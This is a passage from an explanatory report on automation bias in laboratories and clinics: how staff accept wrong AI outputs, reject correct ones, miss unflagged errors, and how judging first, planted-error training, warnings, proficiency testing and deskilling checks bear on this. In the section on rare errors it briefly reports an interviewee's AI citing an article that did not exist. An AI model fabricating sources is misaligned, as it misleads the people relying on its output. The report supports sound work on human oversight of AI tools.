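Experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but with so few cases and such wide scatter, chance could easily explain the difference. There is somewhat better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant increase. But this measure includes any change from the first estimate, even a move away from the advice. Hurried estimates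 probably scatter more, which would raise the figure even if reliance stayed the same.

Participants relied less on the AI as their experience increased, by about 0.06 for each step up through four bands, from under five years to over 15. People who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, while those who felt confident when they could see the AI's output relied on it more. This second group may have felt confident because their answers now matched the AI's, so confidence after seeing an output is a poor reason to skip checking it again.

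### Why a mammography experiment found a much larger effect

An older experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gave figures that look far worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

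| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the pathologists' 7%. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating in cases with a wrong suggestion, including mistakes the radiologists might have made without the suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues counted only switches from right to wrong, and divided them by all assisted judgements, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

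A rough conversion brings the two results much closer:

share of all judgements spoiled ≈ share of suggestions that are wrong × fall in accuracy when they are wrong

In the mammography test, 30% of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones among inexperienced readers, and 37 points lower among very experienced readers. Wrong suggestions therefore caused errors in about 18% and 11% of their judgements, respectively. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the radiologists would have been as accurate with no suggestion as with a correct one.

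The conversion can also be done in reverse. Suppose the pathology AI put four of the 20 patches on the wrong side of the threshold, so that the experts received wrong advice for 112 judgements. If they had first been right in 80 of these, only those 80 could have ended in a harmful switch, and the 38 harmful switches would be 48% of them.

A laboratory needs both the 7%, which measures how much damage one tool did across a whole set of work, and the mammography figures, which show what happens when the tool is wrong. If 1% of suggestions are wrong, a 37-point fall in accuracy on those cases adds only about four wrong judgements per 1,000. If a new stain makes 40% of suggestions wrong, the same fall adds about 150.

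Experience helped in both experiments and in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which compared readings of the same scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The study had only nine readers, so it does not show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography results suggest that they aren't.

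### What people miss when the software is silent

Errors of omission are harder to study, because a reviewer who overlooks something leaves no record of having considered it. One group of researchers addressed this problem by tracking readers' eyes. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

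The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained far more AI errors than normal screening would. But the eye movements support the explanation that people search less where the software has marked nothing. A technologist who studies only the cells that a program has flagged as abnormal would likewise miss any abnormal cells it failed to flag.

### Physicians who could have learned from the outcomes

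Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether people stop trusting a tool when outcomes keep contradicting it. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

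In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, so the physicians were almost exactly right about the second.

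The physicians' own treatment decisions made the AI's labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would have concluded that the AI was right.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so it was useless. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the low-sensitivity group. They had plenty of evidence against this, since the average physician left 19 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated and about 13 of those recovered anyway.

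The experiments show that people can keep accepting a wrong classification despite contrary evidence, but they are weaker evidence of an effect specific to AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, so it was sensible for them to defer to the classification at first. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI made no clear difference. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that they did not attribute to an AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

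If laboratory staff repeat only the tests that the software flags and never audit the rest, they learn how often its flags are right but nothing about the errors it misses.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

When a tool rarely makes errors, reviewers are more likely to miss the ones it does make. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a series of experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showing that people who search images, including newly trained airport screeners, often miss items that seldom appear. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which borrows the idea to study language models, notes that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

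Signal detection theory offers one explanation. It separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how much doubt that person needs before acting. Suppose each label gives a reviewer some amount of doubt. Correct labels cause an average doubt of 0 and wrong labels an average of *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should question a label when the doubt exceeds

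*d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d*

where *p* is the share of labels that are wrong. With *d* = 2, the results are:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Doubt needed to question a label | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's eyesight and knowledge are the same in all three rows. When errors are rare, most doubts are false alarms, so a reviewer who tries to avoid false alarms will let nearly all the errors through. This is a bad policy in a laboratory, where missing a blast does much more harm than looking twice at a lymphocyte. But false alarms take up a reviewer's time every day, while a missed error may never be discovered, so daily experience pushes reviewers towards avoiding false alarms.

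The size of the effect in laboratories is less clear. Cytology screeners are an obvious group to study because they look through slides of mostly normal cells for a few abnormal ones. But when Evered searched the literature in 2005, the search turned up very few papers on visual perception in cytology screening. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of images.

People may also stop checking after a long run of correct outputs, although that run doesn't show whether the tool will be correct with the next bottle of stain. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they checked less when they were rushed, when the stakes seemed low or when they trusted the tool. One participant became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, and said the experience "snapped me out of it". The interviews do not show how long the renewed care lasts.

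### Reviewers who reject correct advice

Reviewers also reject correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion when it comes from distrust of the software. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found that algorithm aversion did more damage than excessive trust. They asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer and its precursors in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has changed. For half of the videos, the endoscopists gave a diagnosis, then watched again with AI markings and gave another. For the other half, they saw the markings first. The table includes 1,034 pairs of decisions, about half of the total, so it appears to cover only the videos that the endoscopists first judged without AI.

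| Endoscopist's diagnosis, before and after | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 629 | 50 |
| Right, changed to wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong, changed to right | 86 | 5 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 154 | 79 |

In 165 cases, or 16%, the endoscopist ended with a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. Wrong advice spoiled a correct diagnosis in only 20 cases, or 1.9%. (The paper's abstract gives 9% as the share of initially correct diagnoses that became incorrect, but that figure is 11 of the 122 changes. The share was 31 of 710, or 4.4%.)

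These totals depend on how often the AI was right, so a fairer measure is what the endoscopists did when they disagreed with it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 86 of 240 cases (36%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 20 of 70 cases (29%). They were nearly as likely to accept bad advice as good advice, and chance could explain the small difference. Their main problem was therefore that they couldn't tell when to trust the AI, rather than that they trusted it too much or too little overall. Farrell's laboratory staff had much the same problem.

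The endoscopists were right in 69% of cases on their own and 74% with the AI. If they had adopted every AI diagnosis, they would have been right in 85%. The researchers put the possible gain at around 16% of cases, but they did not subtract the 55 cases in which the endoscopists were right to disagree with the AI. The net gain would have been about 11 percentage points. In interviews, the endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

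Physicians may also fail to use good advice in written cases. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, now an old model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have rejected correct suggestions, but there are other possible explanations.

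If the tool is usually right, making reviewers more sceptical of all its outputs could lead them to reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

### Recording one's own judgement first

Reviewers might be less prone to anchoring if they commit to an answer before they see the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 members of the public, who judged the guilt of defendants in three invented criminal cases. Some judged each case before seeing an AI assessment, and others judged it afterwards. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

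In the third case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who had. This is good evidence that wrong advice makes people less accurate. The evidence that judging first helps is weaker. After the people who judged first had seen the AI's answer and could revise their own, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of those who confirmed or changed the AI's assessment without judging first, a difference that chance could explain.

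Few participants in either group agreed with the wrong AI. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with it, 32 gave the correct answer, and the other 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. Like the pathologist who moved from 20% to 30%, those who chose "medium" compromised even though they knew better.

Agudo and colleagues cite two other experiments in which judging first did improve decisions. One involved predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested, and the other involved choosing food ingredients. The evidence from ordinary volunteers is mixed but leans in favour. The evidence from clinical staff is thinner. Roser and colleagues used both orders but did not report whether the endoscopists resisted wrong advice better when they judged first. When they did judge first, they still yielded to wrong advice in 29% of the cases where they could. Judging first does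 give laboratories a record of what the reviewer thought before the software could influence them. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the reviewer and the software made the same mistake independently or the reviewer deferred to the software, which is automation bias.

The record is more useful if reviewers also give a reason when they change their minds, because it can then distinguish those who found new evidence, such as an overlooked cell, from those who only felt reassured. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents revised some ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, trust in the AI was the main reason.

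### Hiding the output

A laboratory could go further by never showing the reviewer the software's answer and having a third person settle disagreements. The software's mistakes then cannot influence the reviewer's judgment. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that errors shared by the reviewer and the software are the most dangerous kind, since neither catches them.

But hiding the output also deprives reviewers of correct advice. In Agudo's experiment, correct advice from the AI raised the share of people who got both of the first two cases right from 35% to 63%. If the two cases were independent, that is a rise of 20 points per case, from about 59% to 79%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 29 points. For these volunteers, hiding the output would improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 40% of the time, and few laboratories would keep a tool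 that was wrong that often. It makes more sense to hide the output from anyone who sets a reference standard, and to hide it for a random sample of cases to measure how well the tool and the staff perform.

### Showing uncertainty

According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch and colleagues proposed showing the probability of each output, explaining how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable. Their experiment did not test any of these measures. In Farrell's study, explanations did not make laboratory staff more accurate.

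*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and students on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants recorded their own opinion, then saw the AI's diagnosis, its confidence as a percentage, and a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when it was wrong, so neither judging first nor seeing a percentage removed the problem. Because everyone saw the percentages, the study cannot show whether leaving them out would have made the problem worse.

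In the endoscopy study, the AI's markings sometimes stayed steady on the screen and sometimes flickered. Steady markings accounted for 82% of the endoscopists' changes from a wrong answer to a right one, and 38% of their changes from right to wrong. Endoscopists might do better if they gave less weight to flickering markings, but nobody has tested this rule, and the steady markings may have appeared on easier cases. An uncertainty display would also fail when the tool assigns high confidence to a wrong output.

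### Protecting time

Rosbach's ten-second countdown is the most direct test of time pressure on laboratory experts. It raised their average error by 1.7 points without the AI and 0.5 with it, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Removing a time limit would therefore seem to help modestly, at least for quick visual estimates. But the countdown doesn't closely reproduce a long afternoon with 200 slides still to read, or an interruption like the one that left the ten-month-old boy's blood count half corrected, and either could affect people more.

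*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes shifts, rest and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, so that nobody watches the same output for too long. These are reasonable precautions, since people detect fewer errors as a long watch goes on, but they are proposals rather than results. A laboratory could easily test them by comparing how many known errors its staff catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

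## How people learn to catch errors

Rested staff with plenty of time will still miss an error if they don't know what one looks like. Catching errors takes several abilities, and a person can be good at one and poor at another, so it makes sense to teach and test each ability separately.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

A reviewer needs a sense of what results are plausible. In an ordinary blood count, the haematocrit (the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells) is about three times the haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. A trainee can practise on a count with a haemoglobin of 15.0 and a haematocrit of 36%. Each number looks fine alone, but dividing 15.0 by 0.36 gives 41.7 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of red cells, which is more than red cells normally hold. One possible cause is fat in the sample, which can raise the haemoglobin reading.

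Staff also need to check that a result fits the rest of the case. Chatzistamou (2026), in *The Most Important AI Skill?*, imagines an algorithm that confidently finds cancer in a lymph node, and then the surgeon phones to say that the node came from the wrong part of the body. No one could have learned this from the image. Staff can practise this check by matching reports to request forms, with a few mismatches mixed in.

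Knowing how the tool fails helps a reviewer decide what to check most closely. According to Xu and colleagues, cell analysers are still weak on abnormal lymphocytes and on immature granulocytes, the early stages of some white cells. A trainee can sort a hundred such cells without seeing the software's labels, then check where their own labels differ from the software's.

Not every weakness is worth teaching. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing:

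coverage = errors in the group / all the tool's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose software mislabels 100 of 5,000 cells, and 60 of those errors are among the 150 cells it labels as promyelocytes. Teaching people to check every cell with that label is useful because it covers 60% of the errors, and they would find 60 errors for every 90 correct labels, an error ratio of 0.67. A lesson to check every unusual cell might cover more errors, but people would also have to check a great many correct labels.

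In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that people who had learned a language model's failure patterns were better at predicting when it would fail. Their accuracy when working with the model did not improve, perhaps because people who doubted an answer still did not know the right one. A technologist who doubts a label can at least ask a senior colleague. Failure patterns also varied between models, so a lesson about one version of a tool may not apply to the next. On one set of school mathematics problems, the older GPT-3.5 had five groups of errors worth teaching and GPT-4o had one.

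Some errors are visible only in the raw data. In a PCR test, a machine copies DNA in repeated cycles, and software reports a positive when the sample's fluorescence crosses a threshold. Real copying produces an S-shaped curve. Slow drift in the background fluorescence can also cross the threshold late in the run, but it produces a nearly straight line. In the bench task, learners judge twenty curves with the software's calls hidden.

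The reviewer then has to choose a check that would not repeat the error. In some people's blood, the EDTA in the tube makes platelets stick together, so the analyser may report a dangerously low count when the true one is normal. A second EDTA tube will probably give the same false result. Examining the slide may show the clumps, and using a citrate tube instead often prevents them. Trainees can go through a list of possible follow-up tests and explain which errors each could miss.

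Finally, staff have to be willing to withhold a result. Trainees can practise this with a colleague who plays a doctor on the phone and wants a potassium result immediately, when the control sample has just failed. The trainee has to hold the result, explain why and say what will happen next.

### Planting failures in training

Psychologists in Berlin tested whether people check automation more carefully after seeing it fail. Engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, a program raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening gauges and graphs.

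Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned all 24 students that the program might fail. It did fail during training for half of them, giving no alarm for two of ten faults. After each training unit, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults. In the later test, the program handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had seen failures, 18% overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

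This did not carry over to a new kind of failure. When the program later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, and the two groups did about equally badly. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the gauges more closely when the program reported nothing. By the same logic, a technologist who has practised on mislabelled cells may be no better at finding a blast that the software failed to flag.

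By the time the program missed a second alarm, the groups were nearly equal, at 18% and 22%. The second group had apparently learned from one real failure what the first had learned in training, but in a hospital such a failure could harm a patient.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger experiment with 88 students. Half of them saw the program give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen one before. Up to twenty correct diagnoses and two hours separated the two errors. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last a month.

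Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed to disprove it. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A record that a reviewer opened the raw data is therefore weak evidence that they checked the analysis. It would be better to have trainees write down what they saw and whether it agrees with the software's conclusion.

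*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means eliminate, since two students with early experience of failure still made the error, but reducing the error rate from 20% to 5% is worthwhile.

Feedback is probably essential. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people who got no feedback were fairly good at resisting an assistant's false claims, but later trusted that assistant as much as others trusted a helpful one. They noticed the errors but didn't conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A reviewer who corrects forty cells on one slide may likewise see forty separate mistakes rather than evidence that the stain has changed.

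A laboratory can plant errors in copies of old cases, so that no patient is affected. Showing a trainee six kinds of failure five times each takes 30 errors, or 300 cases if one in ten contains an error. Errors should be much rarer in the final test, because people miss a larger share of them when they seldom occur. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice for hospital clinicians, but does not test them. Nobody seems to have published a trial with laboratory staff, so the best evidence still comes from experiments with students and a simulated spacecraft.

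### Can a warning do the same job?

Warning people about AI errors is much cheaper than giving them a training course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether a warning stops people from picking up a model's bias, which they might then apply even without the model.

Their participants, who were not medical experts, classified pictures of tissue for an invented disease. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the correct answer. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had a particular 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows their error rates on the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

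| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
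| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups made fewer errors than the unwarned groups in every experiment, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. In the first experiment, the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information was statistically clear only in the second half of the AI phase. The second experiment found a clear overall benefit from warnings. In the third, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ clearly in either phase.

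Vicente and Matute nevertheless count the third experiment as a success because, once the AI was off, the unwarned group did clearly worse than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. This argument is indirect, and the direct difference between the warned and unwarned groups, error rates of 15% and 24%, could be chance. Still, the warned groups' error rates without the AI were 9 to 14 percentage points lower in all three experiments, so a warning probably does some good, and it takes only a sentence. It doesn't replace training, because the warned group in the third experiment made eight times as many errors with the AI as people working alone.

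Warnings also made no clear difference on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely to put these pictures in the category its bias favoured than people who had worked alone.

Participants who got no accuracy figure in the first experiment later guessed that 22% of the advice had been wrong, close to the true 17%, but they had followed it anyway. None of the warnings specified where the AI failed. A notice such as "check the 60:40 pictures" might work better, but the experiments did not include one. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), users gave low marks to phrases like "AI can make mistakes" and preferred specific advice on checking. This preference doesn't show that specific advice helps people catch more errors.

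### Trainees who learn from the tool

A biased tool is a particular problem for trainees, who may take its answers as lessons. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the same kind of task to 86 medical students, half of whom had help from a biased AI while the rest worked alone.

Students who had the AI's help made errors on 35% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, compared with 1% for students who worked alone. After the AI was removed, the first group still made errors on 26% of such pictures, and the second group on 1%. The first group also put 76% of the evenly mixed pictures in the category that the AI's bias favoured, compared with 39% for the second. On all other pictures, the first group did very slightly better, both with the AI and afterwards.

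The task was easy, and the students had learned the correct rule and passed a practice test before they saw any advice. But unlike students in good laboratory teaching, they got no feedback once the main task began, and nobody measured how long the bias lasted. If something similar happens with real cells, a technologist who trains with a model that tends to stage cells too early will develop the same bias and miss the errors they are supposed to catch. The problem becomes worse if the technologist later labels cells for a reference standard.

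Trainees also have the most to gain from a good tool. In *Artificial intelligence of digital morphology analyzers improves the efficiency*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2023) had ten junior and intermediate technologists classify white cells from 102 blood samples that an analyser had flagged for review. The technologists worked first with the software's labels, then without them on the shuffled images. Two senior technologists provided the correct answers.

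With the software, accuracy on abnormal cells was about 15% higher in both groups. On normal cells, it was 5% higher for junior technologists and 7% higher for intermediate ones. Each slide took about three and a half minutes less. These gains are large, but they were measured while the technologists were using the software. The technologists did the unaided round afterward. Without an earlier unaided round for comparison, the study can't show whether they learned anything. The summary figures also combine cells the software labelled correctly with cells it got wrong.

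In studies that compare beginners with experienced staff, bad AI advice harms beginners more. In the X-ray experiment by Rainey and colleagues, wrong AI feedback cut students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also finds that young pathologists are the most vulnerable, and recommends teaching them the limits of AI early.

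### Manual practice first

Chatzistamou proposes giving trainees time with each case before they see the algorithm's suggestion, so that they "learn how uncertainty feels". This is plausible, and the students who worked without AI in the tissue experiment acquired no bias from it. But those students had a simple rule to follow. A beginner examining real bone marrow alone will make many mistakes, and practice without correction can turn those mistakes into habits too.

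Some evidence, however, suggests that training with AI can help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six people are far too few to settle the matter, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The task also differs from naming cells, because the endoscopy software only marks a spot on the bowel wall that the trainee might have overlooked, and the trainee then examines it. A cell classifier supplies the name, which leaves the trainee less to work out.

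A reasonable compromise is to have trainees classify each cell themselves, then show them the software's label, and then the reference answer and the reason for it. This takes longer than reviewing labelled cells, but trainees see both their own mistakes and the software's. They can then practice with the software switched on, concentrating on the cell types it classifies least accurately.

### Keeping a library of past errors

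Past errors make good teaching material. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a scheme by Taussig and colleagues in which senior radiology residents present selected reading errors to junior residents for discussion. A laboratory's version could include the blood count of the ten-month-old boy whose neutrophils the software misclassified as eosinophils.

Each case in the library should contain what the reviewer had on the screen at the time, the raw data, the wrong result and the check that exposed it. Trainees should get the screen contents and raw data and make a decision before they see the rest, since nearly any error looks obvious afterwards. The library also needs correct results, including strange ones, because trainees who see only errors will learn to reject everything.

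Digital images make such a collection easy to share. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* reports the experience of SA Pathology, a public laboratory service in South Australia. After introducing digital slides, the service could train twice as many people a year to read blood cells, and it set up an internal testing programme for its 17 laboratories. The paper is the service's account of its own project, and it reports how many people were trained but not how many errors they later caught. There seem to be no controlled studies of error libraries in laboratories.

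### What the rules require of staff

American rules already require laboratories to assess each person's competence. For complex tests, 42 CFR 493.1451 requires a technical supervisor to watch staff test patient samples and maintain instruments, check how they record and report results, review their worksheets and control records, have them test samples with known answers, and assess how they solve problems. The supervisor must do this at least twice in a person's first year and once a year after that. If the method or instrument changes, the supervisor must reassess staff on the new one before they report patient results.

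ISO 15189 lets laboratories decide more for themselves. They must define the competence each job needs, decide how often to assess it, and keep records. They must also authorise people for particular tasks, including reviewing and releasing results.

Neither set of rules has a separate test for people who review AI output, but both allow one. A supervisor could use planted errors as the known samples and an unexplained jump in eosinophils as the problem to solve. The College of American Pathologists' non-binding proposals, by Hanna and colleagues, include competency evaluation for people who use machine learning. A software update may not count as a change of method under the American rule, but a laboratory would be wise to treat it as one if the update could change the labels.

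An assessment needs to count both the errors a person catches and the correct outputs they wrongly reject or change, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. It also needs enough cases. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has scored 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who is performing very poorly, but far too imprecise to rank colleagues.

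### Proficiency testing

Colleagues who trained together can share the same wrong idea, and an internal test written by one of them will not reveal it. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* describes proficiency testing, an external check in which an organiser periodically sends the same unknown samples to many laboratories and compares their answers with the consensus.

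For most regulated tests in the United States, laboratories receive five samples three times a year and must usually get at least four right each time. Their regular staff must test these samples alongside patients' samples, using the routine method. The score is normally for the laboratory as a whole, so one good technologist can hide the weakness of others. Cervical smears are an exception, because each person who reads them must pass a test every year.

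No scheme yet seems to test people and their AI tool together in a way that shows what each contributes. This is partly because of what the organiser sends. If the organiser sends a photograph of a cell, the laboratory's own software may never process it, and the exercise then tests only the person. If the organiser sends a tube of blood that goes through the usual stain, scanner, software and reviewer, the result reflects the whole process, but a correct answer could mean that the software was right and the reviewer did nothing.

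The small number of samples makes this worse. If software is wrong on 4% of cases, it has an 82% chance (0.96⁵) of getting all five samples right, so in most rounds the reviewer would have no error to catch. A useful joint scheme would record both the software's first answer and the reviewer's final one, and include samples on which common tools fail.

Consensus is also a risky reference standard when many laboratories use the same product. Suppose 70% of them use a model that labels a myelocyte as a promyelocyte, and their reviewers accept the label. The consensus will be "promyelocyte", and the laboratories that correctly answered "myelocyte" will be marked wrong. Organisers could avoid this by having a panel set the answer without seeing any software's output, or by choosing samples with a confirmed genetic diagnosis where one exists.

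### Do people lose the skill?

Staff could lose what this training taught them if they seldom work without the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations that Polish endoscopists did without AI before and after their centres started using AI for other examinations. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez.

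That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but others are harder to dismiss. In comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits. Allan Tucker of Brunel University noted that an endoscopy department had undergone major changes during the study.

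In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted how many of 5,013 examinations found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
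| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the team allowed for differences between the endoscopists, the inexperienced group no longer appeared to have kept any of its improvement. Three of the group's seven endoscopists had found polyps less often than the group as a whole before AI, and they did only 56 of its 476 examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's overall figure. The experienced group did not change significantly. The trial therefore found neither learning nor loss of skill.

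The Polish fall can be expressed as an odds ratio, the odds of finding something afterwards divided by the odds before:

(0.224 / 0.776) / (0.284 / 0.716) = 0.73

For the experienced Norwegians, the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval narrowly excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, but a smaller fall remains possible. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different findings.

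A three-year Japanese study of 53 endoscopists, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), also found no general decline. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. This study was not randomised either. The colonoscopy evidence makes a quick and general loss of skill look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a loss in some workplaces or over many years. The design of the tool may matter too. In the Berlin simulation, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most highly automated version.

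No published study seems to have measured whether laboratory technologists get worse at reading cells, spectra or diffraction patterns after using AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, found that the studies it covered seldom raised loss of skill and had not tracked it systematically over time. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* makes a sound argument that embryologists who lose the ability to grade embryos by hand can no longer check the algorithm, but it does not show that they are losing that ability.

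Skills can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. *Development of Machine‐Assisted, Human‐Centred Bone Marrow Cell Classification* cites reports that many young American haematologists do not examine bone-marrow smears themselves, and that many haematologists in Japan overlook poor-quality smears. A laboratory that sees its staff struggle after buying an AI tool could easily blame the tool by mistake.

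Measuring the loss of skill would not be hard. Every six months, staff could classify a fixed number of stored cells without software, with new cells of matched difficulty each time. A comparison group that doesn't yet use the tool could do the same. The first round has to take place before the tool arrives, because nobody can measure the starting point afterwards.

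## Checking analysis written by language models and agents

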